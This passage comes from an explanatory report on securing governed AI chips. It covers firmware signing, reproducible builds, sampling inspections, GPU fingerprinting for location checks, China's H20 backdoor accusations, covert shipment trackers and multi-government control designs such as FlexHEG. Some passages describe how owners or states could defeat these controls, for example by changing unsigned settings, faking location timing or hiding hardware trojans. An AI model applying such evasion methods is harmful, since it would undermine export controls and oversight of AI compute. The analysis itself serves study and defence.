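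Reproducible builds address that attack. The vendor arranges its software so that anyone who compiles the same source code gets the same file, bit for bit. SolarWinds' intruders altered the code only while the company's server was building it, so a second build elsewhere would have produced a different file. The method would not have exposed the Juniper intruders, who changed the source code itself. Outsiders also need the source code to do this check, and AI chip companies keep much of theirs secret. The companies could let a few auditors build it, but the public would then have to trust the auditors.

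Signatures also don't cover some of the data that affects how a device works. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a paper on malware in laser sensors, notes that signing typically covers the main firmware but not calibration tables or configuration settings. If a governed chip's limit were one of these settings, its owner might be able to change it without altering the signed code.

Open source code can still contain serious flaws. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to search Caliptra, OpenTitan and a third open project, OpenPRoT. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown bugs relevant to security, though a bug could count without a demonstrated attack on real hardware. Companies had already reviewed Caliptra, and outside firms had used mathematical methods to verify its design. More bugs probably remain, since 16 of the 25 issues found in five repeated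 scans appeared in only one. The vendor can repair most firmware, but a flaw in the read-only boot code or the chip's logic stays in every chip already made.

### A second signature from the owner

Caliptra requires both the vendor and the chip's owner to sign firmware. A cloud company that owns the chips can test each release and sign only the versions it accepts, so an intruder who has only the vendor's keys cannot install firmware on them. The protection depends on how well the company reviews releases. For example, an owner who automatically signed every SolarWinds update would have signed the altered one too.

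The chip reads the owner's public key from the firmware file and compares it with a fingerprint in the fuses only if the fuses contain one. If they don't, a thief with the vendor's keys could supply any owner key and the chip would accept it, although attestation would still reveal the unfamiliar key to anyone who checked. According to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, an OpenTitan chip's creator or current owner can endorse a new owner's key. Someone who stole the creator's endorsement key might therefore be able to make themselves the chip's owner.

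An owner's signature would protect a governed AI chip against a forged shutdown order but not against the removal of a limit, because an owner who wanted the limit gone would sign. To prevent that, the second signature would have to come from someone else. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes chips that accept an update only if enough stakeholders from a fixed list approve it. The list could include several governments.

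### Seals and arrival checks

Seals, guards and cameras can show whether someone opened a shipment, as the NSA intended with its replacement equipment for Moscow. They would also have hindered the NSA's interception of routers if the customer had checked the seals against a record that did not travel with the boxes. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed.

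When the chips arrive, the customer can check each one's identity against a list of public keys from the factory. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring production publish its own list so that outsiders can compare the lists.

Checking the firmware on arrival might also have revealed the beacons in Syria's routers, if the NSA installed them as altered firmware and the routers had a sound root of trust. Buyers still have to open some of the machines to find an extra component on the circuit board.

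### Inspecting a random sample

A buyer cannot take every machine apart but can inspect a random sample. If a fraction f of the chips has been altered and inspectors examine n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose someone has altered 1 percent of a delivery of 100,000 chips. Inspecting 300 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the inspection destroys the chips and each costs $30,000, the buyer loses $9 million, or 0.3 percent of the delivery's price. If inspectors recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, they need to inspect about 600 for the same chance. The buyer must choose the sample after delivery, because a supplier who knew which chips would be inspected could make sure those were clean.

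Sampling is much less likely to catch a spy who needs only a few devices. If ten of the 100,000 chips contained an implant, the same sample of 300 would have a 3 percent chance of including one. An owner who wants to train a large AI model on unlocked chips has to alter thousands of them, so random inspections after the sale are more likely to detect the tampering. This fits Ansari's argument that governed chips need reliable evidence of tampering, like the evidence nuclear inspectors rely on, rather than unbreakable hardware.

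Inspectors still have to recognise an altered chip. X-rays can show extra parts on a board, but finding a change in a chip's logic usually means grinding the chip down and photographing it with an electron microscope. In 2023, researchers in Bochum, Germany, made 40 small changes to the design files of four chips, then compared the files with such photographs of the chips. They found 37 of the changes. The three they missed were all in the chip with the smallest features, and leading AI chips have far smaller features than that.

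The comparison also needs a trustworthy reference. The NSA could compare its typewriters with ordinary ones because the Soviets had not altered every Selectric. But tampering at a chip factory may affect every chip of that model, including the inspectors' reference chip. Buying reference chips anonymously from several sellers helps against interdiction but not against factory tampering. Inspectors can use the vendor's design files instead, but then they have to trust the files. If the designer deliberately included a weakness, as in Crypto AG's machines, the chip would still match them.

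### Identifying a GPU by its manufacturing differences

Location checks could avoid relying on a device key, which an owner might extract, by recognising the GPU itself from small manufacturing differences. Tee and Happel tested one way to do this in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026).

Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and each unit records the values it reads. The order in which the units reach the counter differs slightly from one GPU to the next, so the recorded values serve as a fingerprint. A random number called a seed determines which part of each unit is used in each round and how long it waits, so a new seed produces a new fingerprint. Before selling a GPU, the vendor would record its fingerprints for many seeds. Later, a server would send one of the seeds, compare the answer with the record and time the response.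 It would use each seed only once, so that the owner could not replay an old answer.

The researchers rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs and ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on every GPU, for 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to match the other two to it by adding up the differences between fingerprints. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time. Using the better match of two runs raised this to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 percent.

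This result is promising, but the test was small. Telling apart 100,000 GPUs is harder than telling apart 24, and the researchers have not shown that fingerprints stay the same as GPUs age, heat up or travel. They also have not shown that an owner cannot simulate a GPU or speed up the calculation. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which is a very long time for a location check. An owner who made the program 1 percent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide up to 4,350 kilometres of extra distance at the speed of light.

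The records would also be a new master secret. Anyone who copied the file of seeds and fingerprints could impersonate a GPU without having it, just as a thief with a SIM card's key can impersonate the card. Daily checks for five years, with eight recorded runs for each seed, would require a large file and about 12 hours of measurements on each GPU before its sale.

### Delays and false alarms

The more people must approve an update, the longer it takes to repair a dangerous flaw. The key that secures the internet's address system is stored in hardware modules, and at least three of seven appointed people must meet in person to unlock them. In February 2020, the operators had to postpone a signing ceremony for several days because a safe would not open. They had planned for delays, but a vendor whose chips were under attack might not be able to wait that long to sign a fix.

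Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring different approvals for different kinds of update. An urgent repair could then need fewer signatures than a change to a limit. The chip would have to distinguish the two reliably, or attackers would disguise the removal of a limit as a repair.

Safeguards can also disable legitimate machines. In August 2024, a Windows update meant to block old, flawed start-up programs prevented some computers from starting Linux. A similar mistake in a data centre could stop thousands of AI chips, and mistakes burned into a chip's fuses are permanent. The risk is greatest with enclosures that destroy the chip when they detect tampering, which Petrie and Aarne also describe. They say false alarms should be rare but give no measured rate.

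Even checks that only raise an alarm can produce too many false alarms. If the 98.8 percent accuracy of a single fingerprinting run held for 100,000 GPUs, checking them all daily would misidentify about 1,200 a day. Investigators would have to repeat most checks before acting, and people might start to ignore the alarms.

### What is in use in 2026

Most safeguards for keys are already in use somewhere, though often not for AI chips. MacDonald and colleagues report that Caliptra is in production for data-centre chips and that OpenTitan chips ship in Chromebooks. A chip built on either design may not have every option switched on.

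| Safeguard | In use | Still a proposal or experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Device keys generated on the chip | Supported by Caliptra and OpenTitan | Separate public lists of keys from each party that monitors production |
| Hardware security modules | Certificate authorities and many vendors | |
| Signing by several holders | Internet address system, cryptocurrency | Licences for AI chips |
| Revocation and rollback protection | Caliptra, ordinary computers | Revocation that reaches chips kept offline |
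| Public logs | Website certificates, Google's Pixel phones, Apple's AI servers | AI chips that refuse unlogged firmware |
| Reproducible builds | Open-source software such as Debian and Tor Browser | Outside checks of secret GPU firmware |
| Second signature | Owner's signature in Caliptra | Approval by a group of stakeholders |
| Seals and arrival checks | Sensitive government shipments | Routine checks under an AI treaty |
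| Electron-microscope inspection | Laboratory studies | Random sampling of AI chips |
| GPU fingerprinting | | Tested on 24 GPUs |

Some of the functions these safeguards would protect are less developed than the safeguards themselves. Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototype of a governed chip that securely counts its own calculations. Another estimate is that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and a further four years to become widespread.

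## The seller's own government as a threat to the buyer

Even if a vendor protects its signing keys from theft, its own government can order it to use them. The seller's government may therefore be the state best placed to track or shut down governed AI chips sold to a foreign buyer. China publicly raised this concern in 2025 about a chip that, according to its maker, had no tracking or shutdown functions.

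### China's questions about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for Chinese data centres, reducing its performance to meet American export rules. The Trump administration banned sales in April 2025 but reversed the ban in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the chip and submit supporting documents.

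The CAC's notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), gives two grounds for summoning Nvidia: American lawmakers had called for exported chips to include tracking, and unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were "already mature". The notice mentions no test result, code or altered chip.

The CAC may have been thinking of Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (May 2025). Congressman Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. They were describing what the chips could support rather than what the chips already did. Foster also wanted to prevent chips from starting without a licence, which Reuters described as technologically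 more complex than checking their location. The article therefore gives little support to the claim about remote shutdown.

Nvidia replied on the day of the summons that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. Its security chief, David Reber, argued in the company's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in kill switch would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control", and compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The post contains no design documents or audit results, so it does not prove Nvidia's denial.

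The Chinese state newspaper People's Daily wanted more than a denial from Nvidia and demanded "convincing security proofs", according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, alleged that a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown, as The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China* reports. Tech Edition (2025) adds that the account cited a 1992 American surveillance initiative and the tracking bill of May 2025. The initiative and the bill are reasons to suspect American intentions, but they are not evidence of what an H20 contains.

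Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times argued mainly that a backdoor was possible. One of them, Wang Xinxi, pointed out that Nvidia's chips have private areas where data is encrypted. But many secure chips need such areas to protect their keys. Paul Triolo, an American specialist on Chinese technology, was sceptical of the accusation because the announcement gave so little detail, according to a reader's comment on Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025).

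Nvidia was probably telling the truth when it said the H20, as sold, had no kill switch. Proof of one would have ruined its business in China and alarmed customers everywhere else. A GPU also receives outside messages through its server, so a customer could block a shutdown command by disconnecting the server from outside networks.

Even if the denial is true, Nvidia could add a backdoor later. The company signs the firmware for its GPUs, and the American government might order it to sign an update that reports a chip's location or disables the chip. A customer can refuse updates, but would then miss security fixes. It is therefore reasonable for China to worry about who controls the chip after the sale, even though its evidence of an existing backdoor was poor.

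Nvidia also had no easy way to prove its innocence. The Chinese AI expert Guo Tao argued in Chinascope's *China Questions NVIDIA H20 Chip Security as Trust Deficit Emerges* that outside oversight is impossible because chip designs are closed.

### What China did about Nvidia's chips

In the weeks around the summons, Chinese authorities sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

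In January 2026, days after Washington approved exports of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, Chinese customs officials told their agents not to let it into the country, according to sources cited in Tech Newsday's *Chinese customs blocks Nvidia’s H200 imports, sources say* (2026). By the end of the month, China had cleared three of its largest technology companies to buy the chip, according to a Reuters report that the Washington Examiner cites. Lawfare describes China as having "simultaneously approved and throttled" the imports.

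It would be odd for Beijing to let its largest technology companies buy more Nvidia chips if it had firm evidence that Washington could switch them off. Officials may have considered the risk acceptable for commercial work but not for government work, which would fit the 2025 guidance. They also had an economic motive for discouraging purchases, since every Nvidia chip sold in China is a potential lost sale for Huawei and other Chinese makers. The public record does not show how much each motive mattered.

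The American government can also stop the sales. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach a measure to the defence bill that would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Chips that Chinese companies already owned would keep working, whereas a kill switch could disable those too.

### Trackers hidden in chip shipments

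Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China. The report relied mainly on two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the practice, who said it applied only to selected shipments under investigation. People in the supply chain described trackers in the packaging of Dell and Supermicro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips, and sometimes inside the servers. Dell said it was not aware of any such government initiative.

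The Reuters report about altered shipments of AI servers is believable, partly because the method is old. Reuters found a court decision about a 1985 case in which American customs officers, with a search warrant, intercepted a shipment of Hughes Aircraft equipment and installed a tracker. But the claims about the servers depend on anonymous sources, and Reuters did not establish how many shipments the authorities had altered.

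The trackers were separate devices that could not control a chip, so they are consistent with Nvidia's denial. But they show that a buyer cannot rely on that denial alone, because the chip maker's government can alter a server in transit even if the maker is honest.

A tracker in the packaging is much easier to find than a change inside a chip, and according to Reuters, some smugglers already searched for trackers. Repeated checks by the chip would continue after the buyer had thrown away the box, which is partly why they appeal to American lawmakers.

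### The Farewell dossier

A tracker helps the police find illegal buyers. In the 1980s, according to one insider, the United States went further and supplied such buyers with technology it had designed to fail.

The Soviet Union was evading Western embargoes by stealing technology or buying it through intermediaries. Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who worked on this programme, gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents showing what the Soviets had already obtained and what they still wanted. The French code-named him Farewell, and President François Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981.

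Gus Weiss, who worked for Reagan's National Security Council, described the American response in *The Farewell Dossier*, a 1996 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Weiss writes that he met CIA director William Casey in January 1982 and proposed supplying some of the items the Soviets wanted, altered to seem genuine at first and fail later. By his account, doctored computer chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

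Vetrov's leak is well established, with both French and American accounts describing it. The sabotage is less certain. Weiss was well placed to know about it, but he was describing the success of his own idea, and he gives no technical details that would let outsiders identify a doctored chip. The Americans probably supplied some faulty goods, but it is unclear how much damage these did.

The most famous claim, that the operation blew up a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982, has much weaker support. It comes from *At the Abyss*, a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, who had also worked on Reagan's National Security Council staff. Reed wrote that doctored control software had caused an explosion as powerful as three kilotons of TNT. Weiss mentions the turbines but neither the software nor an explosion. Vasily Pchelintsev, a former head of the KGB in the region, told *The Moscow Times* that poor construction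 had caused the blast he remembered from that year. He had reasons to deny an American success, but no published Soviet record or satellite image supports Reed.

Buyers of smuggled AI chips are in a similar position to the Soviets. They cannot ask the vendor to confirm that a chip is genuine without revealing that they have it, and they may have to accept whatever their intermediary delivers. A government that learned of the order could supply altered chips through the same intermediary.

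Weiss thought the operation would be useful even if the Soviets discovered it, because they would then distrust everything they had collected. Rumours of backdoors could similarly make smugglers' customers distrust the chips they buy today, but those rumours would also deter lawful buyers, whose trust Nvidia needs.

### Is a disclosed location check a backdoor?

Supporters of location checks say that a function everyone knows about is not a backdoor. *The Chip Security Act*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, defines a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access to a system. A timed location check would locate a chip only to within about 50 miles. It could run as software under the owner's control and would not reveal what the chip was calculating or affect its performance. The vendor would hold the data and notify the government only if it had credible evidence of diversion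 or tampering.

The group also quotes a clause in the Chip Security Act that bars interpreting the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group calls this an explicit prohibition, but a law that doesn't require a kill switch could still leave a company free to install one. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft goes further and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process.

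A later law could change the limits. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). A foreign buyer could reasonably see location checks as a first step towards requiring a licence. Supporters can answer that buyers would have some warning because Congress would have to debate such a bill in public, but the warning would not help much if an update could add the licence check to chips they already owned.

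In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025), a government relations strategist, argues that any tracking system would become a target for hackers and would burden honest companies while smugglers evaded it. He says smugglers could easily route location signals through proxies, but this is a weak objection to a timed check with signed answers, because a proxy only adds delay. His warning that tracking could expose sensitive sites is stronger. A 50-mile radius would not identify a building, but a foreign defence ministry might not want an American company to know even that much.

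Nvidia's post cites the Clipper chip of the 1990s as evidence that built-in access creates weaknesses for others to exploit. The supporters reply that Clipper could expose the content of private messages, whereas a location check could not. Clipper's best-known flaw also does not quite fit Nvidia's argument. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access, by trying random values until one passed a 16-bit check. The flaw did not help outsiders read users' messages, so it should concern governments that want to control a chip more than the chip's owners.

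The harm an intruder could do depends on the function. Someone who took over a location service could learn or falsify where chips were, while someone with the keys to a shutdown function could turn them off. Limiting what the function can do therefore reduces the risk, unless someone can use the vendor's firmware key to add the omitted capability later.

Nvidia accepts "optional software features, controlled by the user", and the Action Fund quotes similar words to support location checks. The distinction between optional and compulsory features has become harder to apply since November 2026, when Nvidia made its monitoring software compulsory for some foreign cloud companies.

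Each side also claims that the other's policy would drive buyers to Chinese suppliers. Transformer describes the fear that foreign governments would distrust tracked chips and turn to Huawei, although Huawei's products were far behind. The Action Fund replies that without tracking, the United States would have to restrict sales to any country where smuggling was likely, and those countries would then look to buy from China.

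China's behaviour does not settle this argument. Ten days before the summons, its Ministry of State Security had suggested using domestic chips for key confidential positions, which fits the critics' prediction. The later H200 approvals suggest that companies will buy foreign chips they distrust if the performance is good enough. China is also an unusual customer, with its own chip industry and a long dispute with Washington. A country with neither might accept location checks in return for easier access to the best chips.

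### Sharing control between governments

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, proposes a design called FlexHEG that is meant to remove the need to trust a single government. The design puts an open-source "guarantee processor" in the same tamper-proof enclosure as the AI chip. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, which can check how the chip is being used and, if configured to, enforce rules.

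The chip's owner alone or a group of states could hold the power to change those rules. If three of five governments had to approve each change, Washington could not add a shutdown order by itself. The designers also keep the circuit that detects tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the chip's self-destruction remotely.

To keep security fixes up to date, the guarantee processor could block the AI chip unless it received new firmware regularly, for example every three months. The approving governments could then shut down the chips in another way, by refusing to approve any update.

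If m of n governments must approve an update, any m of them can change the rules, but any n − m + 1 can block every update. For five governments, the numbers are as follows.

| Approvals needed | Governments needed to change the rules | Governments needed to stop the chips by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

If every government must approve each update, the buyer's government can veto harmful changes, but any other government can shut down the chips by withholding approval, since they stop working without updates. The chips could instead keep running under the old rules when no update arrived, but then an owner could refuse an update to keep a flaw it found useful. A compromise would be to guarantee certain uses permanently. The proposal lists "irrevocably allowed workloads" among its possible baseline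 rules, which might let a hospital, for example, keep its chips running whatever the governments decided about large training runs.

The choice of governments matters as much as their number. A rule requiring votes from three of five governments would not reassure China if three of the five were close American allies. Intelligence agencies have also cooperated secretly across borders, as the CIA and BND did at Crypto AG, so a buyer might want its own government, or one it trusts, to have a vote.

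Moving to shared control would also be difficult. Under the proposal, American export controls and demand for better security would drive the early development of FlexHEG, and international governance would come later. Foreign buyers might therefore receive chips whose rules one government had set, along with a promise to share control later. They would need proof that each chip had accepted the new group's keys and permanently stopped accepting the old ones.

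### Could a buyer check the delivered chip?

All of this assumes that the factory built the published design. The firmware is easier to check than the hardware, because outside experts can use reproducible builds. But a buyer who then queries the chip to find out what firmware it is running has to trust the result. A chip altered during manufacture could report the right fingerprint while running something else.

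The buyer therefore has to examine the hardware. A factory converts the published logic into a physical layout, then into the masks that print the circuit on silicon, and someone could alter the design at each step. To compare delivered chips with the design, inspectors would need the layout as well as the source code. If the seller's government had altered every chip, thoroughly inspecting one could be enough to find the change, but a random sample would probably miss a change to only a few.

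A thorough inspection is difficult even with the right documents. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that a factory could sabotage a circuit by changing the doping of its transistors, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. The wiring looked unchanged. In a random number generator based on Intel's design, the change made the output predictable to the attacker, but the generator still passed its tests. A year later, Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed that an electron microscope could reveal such changes, but only with extra work.

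FlexHEG has an advantage here because its guarantee processor could be much simpler than a GPU. A manufacturer could also make it with an older process, whose larger features are easier to photograph. A country with good laboratories might therefore become fairly confident about the processor.

The buyer would learn much less about the AI chip than about the guarantee processor beside it, because Nvidia or another vendor would probably keep the chip's design secret. The guarantee processor could block an unauthorised command from outside, but it might not detect a trigger hidden in ordinary data. A hidden timer could stop the chip after three years without any message.

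The enclosure makes checking even harder. It must stop owners from reaching the circuits to remove a limit, so it also stops an honest owner from looking for a backdoor. Buyers could inspect a chip only by triggering the tamper response, which would probably destroy it, and they could never use the chips they had inspected.

FlexHEG's designers therefore want all parties to monitor the supply chain for the guarantee processors and enclosures. Inspectors from the buyer's country could watch production, keep samples and choose finished devices for testing. The vendor would have to let a rival state's experts into its factories, where they might learn trade secrets. A smaller country without such experts would have to trust another country's inspectors to report honestly.
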